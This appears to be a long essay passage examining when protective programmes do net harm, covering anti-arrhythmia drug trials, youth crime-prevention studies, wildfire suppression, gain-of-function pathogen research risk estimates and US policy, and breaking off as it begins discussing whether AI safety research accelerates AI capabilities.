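A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

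The drugs were very good at suppressing the extra beats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which a single dose of flecainide, one of these drugs, removed every extra beat in all 35 patients for between an hour and a day, with only minor side effects. American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. By then, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

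*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results of a trial in people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators assigned 755 of them to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to have died of a rhythm disturbance (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to have died of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving patients either drug. A second trial, of a third drug, also ended early because more patients died on the drug than on the placebo.

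These figures give a minimum for the offset share. For every death on the placebo there were 2.5 on the drugs. Even if suppressing extra beats prevented every death that would otherwise have occurred, the drugs caused 2.5 deaths for each one they prevented, an offset share of 250%. If they prevented only half of those deaths, the share was 400%. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the minimum share was 160%.

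The drugs did stop the extra beats, so they failed for some other reason. Patients on the drugs had rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart about as often as patients on the placebo, but were more likely to die from them. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that researchers attributed the deaths to scarred heart muscle and areas still short of blood.

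A doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths in ordinary practice. Suppose 3% of patients would die within a year without the drug and 7.5% with it. A doctor treating 20 patients would expect 0.6 deaths without the drug and 1.5 with it, and would have no reason to blame the drug for one more death among people who had recently had a heart attack. But the doctor would see every patient's heart monitor readings improve. Commercial interests may have made matters worse. The philosopher Bennett Holman considers the episode a case of massive bias from drug company sponsorship.

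The finding of net harm is sound, but it applies to a particular group of patients. About eight in ten had joined the trial soon after their heart attack, and few had had surgery or other procedures to restore blood flow. Both recent reviews of flecainide criticise doctors for later avoiding the drug in people with quite different heart conditions, on which the trial had no data.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

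Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts in 1935 to test his belief that a friendly adult could steer a boy away from crime. Psychologists matched boys aged 5 to 13 in pairs, using 142 characteristics, and the study's director tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study from 325 pairs to 253.

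NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that, 30 years after the study began, about two thirds of the men who had been counselled as boys thought the programme had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. Without a control group, the programme would have looked like a success, because the men couldn't know how their lives would have gone without counselling.

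The first two follow-ups found no significant effect. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) report in *Cohort Profile* that by 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 untreated men had been convicted of a serious crime. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men, then about 47 on average, and found that those who had received help were significantly more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated men were more likely to have another.

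This is good evidence that the programme did not reduce crime, but weaker evidence that it did harm. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences could have arisen by chance. The first analysis also did not account for the pairing or address whether the 26 untraced men differed from the rest, though a later one used 241 complete pairs. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson found that the coin tosses had, by chance, left the untreated boys better off on 19 of 20 measures before the programme started, although the differences were small.

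Welsh and colleagues returned to the men's death records when the survivors were between 84 and 92. By then 446 of the 506 men had died, and the researchers concluded that the earlier effect on mortality had not persisted. Eighteen treated men and 14 untreated men had died before 40. Over the whole period, the treated men's death rate was 18% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but most of the interval corresponds to a higher death rate among the treated men.

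McCord later argued that the summer camps did the damage, because boys with little supervision encouraged one another's bad behaviour. Criminologists call this "deviancy training", and Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, discusses it as a general way prevention programmes can cause harm. According to ScienceBlog's summary of a 1999 paper by McCord and two psychologists, boys who went to camp more than once did worst. However, the counsellors chose which boys to send, and may have chosen those already heading for trouble. Comparing each boy with his untreated partner does not remove this bias, since nobody selected the partners for camp. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still considers peer influence the likely cause.

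Direct observation gives the idea some support. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) describes a study in which researchers watched nearly 400 activities at an after-school programme. Children were more likely to reward each other's misbehaviour when an activity had little structure. But other researchers doubt that this matters much, because such children spend far more time with similar friends outside the programme.

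### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers who have been in trouble, or might get into it, to visit a prison. Inmates describe life there, often brutally, and the teenagers are supposed to leave too frightened to commit crimes. People who watch a visit can see that the teenagers are frightened, but not what the teenagers do afterwards.

Following up only the visitors could also mislead. Suppose 20% of such teenagers would be arrested within six months without a visit, and 30% are arrested after one. The programme could truthfully report that 70% of its visitors had not been arrested, even though it had raised the arrest rate by half.

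Welsh and Rocque count seven studies that compared prison visitors with a control group. Five found no significant effect and two found significant harm. Both harmful results came from randomised trials. One, with 60 boys in Michigan, tested a single tour of a reformatory, and the other, with 82 boys in New Jersey, tested a session with prisoners. If the visits had no effect, two or more significantly harmful results out of seven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

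The five studies without a significant effect are not strong evidence that the visits are harmless, because trials this small can miss a large effect. If 5 of 30 boys reoffended without a visit, about 12 of 30 would have to reoffend after one for the difference to reach statistical significance. Combining the trials makes an effect easier to detect. When the criminologist Anthony Petrosino and colleagues did so for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social programmes, they found more offending among teenagers who had visited a prison.

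Nobody has established why the programme did harm. The boys went in groups, so they may have influenced one another, although a single visit leaves little time for that. Taking part may also have led them to see themselves as criminals.

### Putting out every wildfire

In 1910, fires burned three million acres in Montana, Idaho and Washington. *Estimating Climate-Sensitive Wildfire Risk and Tree Mortality Models* recounts that the US Forest Service then made putting out all fires a major goal and also stopped controlled burns. By the number of fires contained, this has worked very well. US crews stop 97–99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares (300 acres), but the largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned.

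Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, distinguish two ways in which putting out fires can make later ones worse. In the "suppression paradox", dead wood and undergrowth build up because no small fire clears them, and they then feed a bigger fire. Cappelen and colleagues had this paradox in mind when they compared AI safety measures to putting out small forest fires. The "suppression bias" has an immediate effect. Crews can put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme.

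People fight fires in almost every forest, so Kreider and colleagues could not compare real forests with and without suppression and instead simulated millions of fires. Each fire started in the same place and weather under five policies, ranging from no suppression to the greatest effort crews could make. They repeated this for increasingly dry conditions and increasing amounts of fuel.

In the model, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large with maximum fire suppression as with none. Maximum suppression raised average severity by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of climate change would. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned with maximum suppression, compared with 4% with none.

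These results do not show that suppression does net harm. Suppose a forest would have 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones, and crews put out 85 of the mild fires and one of the severe ones. Severe fires then make up 64% of the remaining fires instead of 10%, but their number falls from 10 to 9. In the simulation, suppression can only make a given fire smaller, and Kreider and colleagues state that it reduces the total area burned.

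Only the build-up of fuel could reverse this, and the simulation did not let one fire affect the fuel available to the next. When fuel increased at the rate that Kreider and colleagues estimated for suppressed forests, the simulated area burned under maximum suppression grew by 3.7% a year. If suppression prevents 90% of burning at first, and fuel would have stayed constant without it, a rough calculation suggests that this growth would offset about 33% of the initial reduction in annual burning after 38 years and all of it after about 63. If suppression prevents 99% of burning at first, offsetting the whole reduction would take about 127 years. The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, although in reality wood rots and large fires use up fuel.

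The 90% figure is plausible for a determined effort. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression cut the area burned by up to about 89%, compared with about 9% for a more opportunistic strategy.

The evidence therefore suggests that the harms of firefighting offset much of its benefit, and increasingly so over the decades, but not that firefighting as a whole does net harm. Putting out mild fires far from homes more plausibly does net harm. In the simulation, letting mild fires spread while fighting more intense ones reduced the share burned at high severity by about 17% compared with no suppression. Kreider and colleagues recommend fighting fires aggressively near buildings and letting more of them burn elsewhere, where that is safe. This would mean more frequent light smoke,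 and it would not always be practical.

### What the harmful cases have in common

The harm in each of these cases came from what the programme itself did, not from people taking more risks because they felt safer. The drugs acted on damaged hearts, counsellors sent boys to camp together, and crews put out fires that would have burned off fuel. Unlike drivers, the patients could not notice the added danger and limit it.

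People had also judged each programme by something easier to observe than its real purpose, and by that measure each looked good. Doctors looked at extra heartbeats, counsellors at how the boys responded to them, prison staff at frightened faces and fire services at the number of fires contained. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits drug trials with letting doctors assess final outcomes such as death instead of these substitutes. A good result on a substitute measure isn't a sign of harm, since many treatments that improve one also save lives.

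Finally, researchers could count the outcome that mattered. This was easiest for the heart drugs, because deaths were common enough to show a difference within ten months. Studies of the prison visits needed only arrest or court records, but researchers had to follow the Massachusetts boys for 30 years. For wildfires, researchers can count the area burned but have no comparable forest without suppression, so it is still disputed whether suppression does net harm.

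### How often protective programmes backfire

Welsh and Rocque made the most direct attempt to count harmful programmes. They went through 15 Campbell Collaboration reviews covering 574 studies of programmes meant to prevent crime or reoffending. Of 645 results, 22 (3.4%) showed a statistically significant increase in crime.

| Type of programme | Results | Significant benefit | No significant effect | Significant harm |
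|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Police and social work visits after domestic violence | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Military-style boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Anti-bullying programmes | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| All 15 types | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 |

The true rate of harm could be lower than 3.4%. With the usual test of significance, about 2.5% of programmes that have no effect will appear harmful by chance. If all the programmes without a significant benefit had no effect, chance would produce about ten of the 22 harmful results. Only three of the 22 came from randomised trials, so in the others the people in the programme may have been more likely to reoffend to begin with. Ten of the 22 studies also found benefits or no effect on other outcomes.

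But the true rate could also be higher. Small studies miss harm, and researchers may not report results that make a programme look bad. About two thirds of the results showing harm came from unpublished reports and dissertations, which reviewers have to search for. The Cambridge-Somerville study was not in any of the 15 reviews. The programme it tested resembled modern mentoring, for which the reviews contain no results showing harm.

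Medicine has larger counts, but they cover "medical reversals", which are established practices that turned out to be no better than doing less or using an older treatment, whether or not they did harm. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, which cannot count as reversals, and the figure is 24% among the 1,644 trials of established practices. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

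Most of these practices were probably useless or unnecessary rather than harmful on balance, but some did harm. Hospitals used long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, but the stockings made almost no difference (10% of patients with them had clots, and 10.5% without). Side effects such as skin damage affected 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who did not. In another trial, a wearable activity tracker did net harm, as people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years with the tracker and 5.9 kg without it.

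Researchers choose which practices to test and may favour those they already doubt, which would make reversals look more common than they are. Later systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive for 28%, and the rest had no review.

These counts all concern single programmes or treatments, so they can't be used as the probability that a whole field does net harm. Nobody has evaluated a few hundred fields in the same way. A field can also do good overall while containing harmful programmes, as programmes for young offenders do with Scared Straight. Pappas and Dent (2021), in *The 40-year debate*, combined 48 reviews and meta-analyses of these programmes and found that they reduced reoffending on average, by an amount roughly equivalent to a fall from 55% to 46%.

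A field can also do net harm even if most of its programmes help, because the share of harmful programmes does not show how much harm they do. Suppose 96 out of 100 programmes save ten lives each and the other four kill five people each. The field then saves a net 940 lives. If one of those four kills 10,000 people instead, the field causes 9,055 more deaths than it prevents.

Trials would also miss any harm that falls equally on people inside and outside a programme, such as a pandemic that research had made more likely.

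## Risk estimates for research that makes pathogens more dangerous

No trial could show whether research that makes pathogens more dangerous has raised the risk of a pandemic, so scientists who disagree about the research have tried to calculate that risk from laboratory records and models.

The dispute began in 2011, when groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States produced versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, rarely passes between people, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died by then. Fouchier described the new version as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

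Defenders of the experiments said the results would help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains early and help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Critics replied that one escape could kill more people than the research would save. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals, so that it could have the risks and benefits assessed.

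### Infections, spread and deaths

In December 2014, two critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, published a sample calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread worldwide and by the number of people it would then kill.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that someone in a laboratory catches the virus, per year | 0.2% |
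| Chance that such an infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected in a flu pandemic | 24% to 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% |

The 0.2% comes from American laboratories that handle especially dangerous microbes and toxins. Over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), they reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. Multiplying 0.2% by the chance of worldwide spread gives a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of starting a pandemic for each laboratory-year. The last two rows imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths if that happens. (The paper prints 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because the paper's final result fits the higher number.)

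Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of this work would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Most laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic, since a laboratory with a 0.01% annual risk of starting one would do so only about once in 10,000 years.

If natural flu pandemics kill 10 million people every 30 years, an average of about 330,000 a year, a laboratory expected to cause 2,000 deaths a year would break even by preventing 0.6% of the pandemic deaths. A laboratory expected to cause 1.4 million deaths a year would do net harm even if it prevented every natural flu pandemic.

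Lipsitch and Inglesby said their figures could be too high, because most laboratories doing this work have better containment than those in the records, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They said the figures could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, whose infections they left out, and because some countries have looser standards than the United States. Using records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases instead, they got a higher estimate of 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

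### An escape every 33 billion years

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same American records and concluded that a virus would escape from his own laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about one pandemic per laboratory every 800 years, a rate about 40 million times higher.

Fouchier thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll was too high but gave no figure of his own, so the whole gap between their risk estimates comes from the chances of infection and spread. He estimated an infection rate about 2,000 times lower than theirs and a chance of spread 20,000 times lower.

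| Fouchier's change to the calculation | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which the records showed none, and treat this as fewer than one | 4 times |
| Count risk per person, with 10 people in the laboratory instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 times |
| Allow for better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Allow for vaccinating the staff | 2.9 times |
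| Allow for antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Assume that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine exposed workers, who then meet at most one person instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times |

Some of these changes are reasonable. Fouchier's staff handled the virus in airtight boxes through fitted gloves, which most laboratories at the same safety level do not require. But he had no data on how much safer this made them and assumed a factor of ten. He also assumed the hundredfold reduction in shedding. Quarantine helps only if someone notices the exposure in time. Without those three factors, the estimate would be one escape in about 330,000 years.

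Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row. By the usual statistical rule, finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to three in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% they had used. It does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. They estimated that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would reduce shedding by a factor of five to eight, not 100. Many workers in the American records had already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so lowering the risk again for these measures would count their benefit twice.

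A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of the safeguards together as if one mistake could not defeat several of them. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Airtight boxes and vaccinated laboratory staff do not protect a worker in another building who does not know that a sample is infectious. If such a mistake infected somebody once in 100,000 laboratory-years, and the infection had a 5% chance of spreading worldwide, these mistakes alone would cause a pandemic once in 2 million laboratory-years. That is over 16,000 times as often as Fouchier estimated, however good the safeguards inside the laboratory were.

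Fouchier's estimate is therefore much too low to believe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate could still be too high for the best laboratories, and they agreed that a full assessment should assume that extra precautions reduce the risk somewhat.

Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of experiments on flu transmission had produced no recorded infections among laboratory workers. This is weak evidence, because infections would be rare even at the rate his critics assumed. If 14 laboratories each worked for ten years with a 0.2% annual risk, there would be a 76% chance of no infections.

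Accidents with other pathogens have been more common. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. None led to a pandemic, but they show that viruses do escape from secure laboratories.

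### The government's own assessment

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. Gryphon modelled the same chain from infection to local outbreak to pandemic, but in much more detail. Its main results compared altered viruses with natural ones.

The minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016), which advised the government, record Gryphon's findings. A flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose more risk of a pandemic than any known natural strain. The assessment, finished before COVID-19, also found that natural bird flu viruses and coronaviruses did not spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, so making them more contagious could add a great deal of risk. Gryphon found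 that theft and other deliberate acts deserved as much attention as accidents.

Comparisons like these leave out how dangerous the work is overall. An experiment ten times as risky as one with a natural virus may be acceptable if the natural virus has a one in a billion chance of causing a pandemic, but not if the chance is one in a thousand. Gryphon's summary used the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people, as its comparison for pandemic flu research. Inglesby objected that an experiment is not acceptable just because it is no worse than the 1918 virus. Another panellist, Steve Eubank, compared the research with not doing it, which carries no chance of an accident with the altered virus.

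Gryphon relied on comparisons because the data for anything better did not exist. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that human error was the largest source of risk in their assessment. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They had to take most other rates from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents, or even of how many high-containment laboratories it had.

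The firm's report did contain some estimates of absolute risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) takes from it a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic. That is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. If such a pandemic killed between 4 million and 80 million people, Gryphon's range for natural flu viruses, the research would cause an average of 80 to 80,000 deaths a year. With 330,000 natural pandemic deaths a year, the research would have to prevent between 0.02% and 24% of them to offset the deaths it caused. An altered virus could also be deadlier than a natural one.

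Rocco Casagrande, who led the assessment, told the NSABB that the absolute estimates were its weakest part and should not be the basis for policy. He thought people should decide how much risk was acceptable. The two sides disagreed about that, so the assessment could not settle the dispute.

Both sides also objected to Gryphon's methods. Fouchier complained that Gryphon ignored extra safety measures like those in his laboratory. Kanta Subbarao, a flu researcher at the NIH, said it understated the danger of not doing the research. David Relman of Stanford University said it assumed American safety standards everywhere, even though laboratories in other countries could repeat published experiments with less protection. Relman and Inglesby both thought it overstated the benefits. Gryphon had interviewed researchers who used both altered viruses and safer alternatives, but had trouble reaching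 those who used only the alternatives.

### Whether the findings were useful

Public health officials did use the results of the ferret experiments. CDC virologists reported that they sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the experiments had linked to spread. They also used such mutations to judge the threat from another bird flu virus, H7N9. But these responses help only if the mutations are a reliable warning, and Lipsitch and Inglesby found no evidence that the mutations had led officials to better decisions.

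The 2009 pandemic gives some reason to doubt that particular mutations reliably identify dangerous viruses. The pandemic virus lacked one mutation that experts regarded as a danger sign, so officials looking for it might have paid more attention to less dangerous viruses. When the mutation later appeared in some samples, it did not make the virus more contagious or harmful, as an experiment in Fouchier's own laboratory had shown. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a result from one strain may not hold for another.

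If ferret-adapted viruses spread poorly between people, as Fouchier argued they may, the estimated risk of the research is lower, but so is its likely benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby give an example in which only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, but officials who relied on the ferret results would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four. Fouchier maintained that the experiments were still useful for understanding how viruses spread through the air, as long as researchers checked the results before applying them to people.

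Another possible benefit was proof that bird flu could become contagious in mammals after only a few mutations. No safer experiment could have shown this so directly, and some flu experts had doubted that H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat. However, Peter Palese, a leading doubter, remained unconvinced that the result applied to people. Several countries had begun stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations.

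Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, argue that there are safer and better ways to study how flu spreads and how to prevent it. If they are right, most of the benefit of the dangerous experiments should not be counted, because the same money could fund safer research that produces the same knowledge. For example, if a grant for transmission experiments would prevent 1,000 deaths and the same grant for safer research would prevent 800, only the additional 200 should be weighed against the risk of an escape. If the safer research would prevent 1,200, the transmission experiments would have no net benefit to weigh against that risk.

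Gryphon's findings were more favourable to the research. Gryphon concluded that gain-of-function methods were the only effective way to make enough good seasonal flu vaccine, and that they helped in judging pandemic threats in ways other methods could not. The vaccine finding supports the ferret experiments less than it seems to, because manufacturers need vaccine strains that grow quickly in eggs or cells, and producing them does not require making a dangerous virus more contagious in mammals.

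The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale objected to any attempt to quantify the benefits. They argued that nobody can calculate in advance what basic research will be worth, because important discoveries often have unexpected uses. If so, an estimate that counts only foreseeable benefits will be too low.

Research that makes pathogens more dangerous may have unforeseen benefits, but so may the research that the money would otherwise fund. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that unforeseen discoveries are a good reason to fund science but not to prefer dangerous experiments to safe ones. The unforeseen benefits on each side roughly cancel unless there is a specific reason to expect more from one of them. The argument does hold against a proposal to stop the experiments and fund nothing in their place.

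More than ten years later, the evidence on benefits is still limited. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. It found no broad agreement on how far this work had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19. The review could not have settled the question, because seven of the 11 articles and other works found in its literature search were commentaries.

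### Which research the dispute is about

The term "gain-of-function research" covers far more than experiments that could start a pandemic, though critics often speak of it as a single field. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. That definition would include changing a harmless microbe so that it makes a useful protein.

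The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, used machine learning to map published research around the world that makes pathogens more dangerous. Its report also covered loss-of-function research, which weakens pathogens. The two often serve the same purpose, since a scientist can learn what a gene does by adding or removing it.

The disputed experiments are a small part of influenza and coronavirus research. When the 2014 pause began, the NIH had more than 250 active projects with influenza, a coronavirus, SARS or MERS in the title, and the pause affected 18. The NSABB also found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need additional oversight.

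Knowing whether the whole field does net harm would be little help in deciding which experiments to stop. Suppose 100 projects each prevent 100 deaths, but two of them also carry a risk of 3,000 expected deaths each. The field would prevent 10,000 deaths and cause an expected 6,000, so it would do net good. Stopping those two projects would still avoid all 6,000 expected deaths and give up only 200 of the lives saved. If the two carried 6,000 expected deaths each, the field would do net harm, but the other 98 projects would still be worth keeping.

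Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that the risks of making bird flu more contagious clearly outweighed the benefits, but that other experiments covered by the pause might be worth resuming.

### The origin of COVID-19

The argument was mostly among scientists until the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory and that scientists may have altered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces an analysis by Nishant Sirohi that described the virus's origin as unresolved in November 2026.

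Knowing where the virus came from would matter less to the risk estimates than the political argument suggests. If it spread to people from animals, that would show that natural pandemics are a serious danger, which both sides already accept. If an unaltered virus escaped from a laboratory, that would be evidence about the danger of collecting and storing viruses, and about how easily infections get out, but not about the danger of making viruses more contagious. Only the escape of an altered virus would be a direct example of what the critics feared. It would make estimates like Fouchier's very hard to defend for laboratories in general, though he calculated the risk only for his own.

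The possibility made the research much harder to defend in public, even though the question had not been answered. Many people who had never heard of the ferret experiments now had a reason to worry about laboratory accidents.

### From a pause to a ban

In 2016 the NSABB advised the government to review the most dangerous proposals individually before funding them. Among other conditions, a proposal's benefits had to justify its risks, and there had to be no safer method that could answer the same question equally well. New rules in 2017 adopted this approach and replaced the pause. Under these rules, the Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

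The reviews did not satisfy people who wanted to know how officials weighed risks against benefits. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department define its terms more clearly and tell the public more about who conducted the reviews and how they applied the criteria. The department had not done so by December 2025.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered stronger oversight of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and suspended federal funding for it until a new policy was ready. The NIH suspended projects that June. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), it paused 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so a laboratory escape would be very unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

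The new policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for seven categories of research, including work that could make a pathogen more contagious or better able to evade the immune system. It also forbids reviving extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. The rules seem to apply to all pathogens, whereas earlier rules focused on those that could cause a pandemic. A new government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal money and become ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

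CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. For now it covers only federally supported work, but a working group will consider rules for private research.

Microbiologists objected that the ban could increase the danger. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called for investment in safer facilities instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research". Martonicz (2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

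The ban does net harm if the forbidden experiments would have prevented more deaths than they risked causing, so the argument against the ban needs the same evidence as the argument against the research. Critics of the ban have good reason to say that it may stop valuable work, especially on diseases such as tuberculosis, but they have not shown that the most dangerous experiments prevented enough deaths to justify their risk.

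The ban could also backfire by moving research to less careful laboratories. If a quarter of the banned work continued elsewhere at more than four times the risk, the total risk of an accident would rise. Patnaik describes oversight as mostly national and fragmented, which makes such a shift easier. But the work depends on money and skilled staff, so much of it may stop when federal funding does.

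Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. Researchers have to judge for themselves whether a project could cause serious harm, and because the wording is vague, one university could stop harmless work while another allows a dangerous experiment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who had argued against a precautionary approach in 2016, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious diseases.

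The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It is unclear whether agencies met that date or how strictly they will interpret the seven categories.

The ban stops US government funding for these experiments, at least for now, but it doesn't settle whether they do more harm than good. Parliament had almost three years of casualty figures to consult when it made Britain's seat belt law permanent, while the July 2026 policy followed no comparable measurement of accidents or benefits. That doesn't make the policy a mistake, because a government that waits for an escape to measure the risk may wait until millions of people have died. How much risk to accept for a possible benefit is also partly a question of values.

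Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without dangerous experiments. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national system for reporting laboratory accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation has had since the 1970s. In August 2026 the NIH proposed a separate safety policy for all research it funds that involves biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked for opinions on a draft incident report form by October 19. Good records would show how often laboratory workers become infected and which precautions help, but they would be much less useful for estimating how far an altered virus would spread or how many people it would kill.

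## Evidence on whether AI safety research speeds up AI capabilities

Critics of AI safety research worry more about the effects of its success than about accidents, which are how research on dangerous pathogens might cause a pandemic. A method that makes an AI system do what people want also makes the system more valuable, and the company that owns it can spend the extra income on building a more powerful one. If dangerous systems then arrive sooner, people have less time to prepare for them.

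AI safety work could speed up AI capabilities in three ways. First, safety researchers may invent methods that improve products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Second, people worried about AI may found or fund companies that then compete to build it. Third, tests meant to reveal danger may give developers a target to aim for. These tests may also do damage directly.

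The argument is strongest when critics combine these points. Concern about safety drew talented researchers into AI, some of them developed the method that helped turn language models into a mass product, and that product set off a wave of investment. One of those researchers now runs a leading AI company. Unlike the race models, this argument doesn't depend on developers becoming less careful, because the safety work itself adds to capabilities.

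### What RLHF does and how much it mattered to ChatGPT

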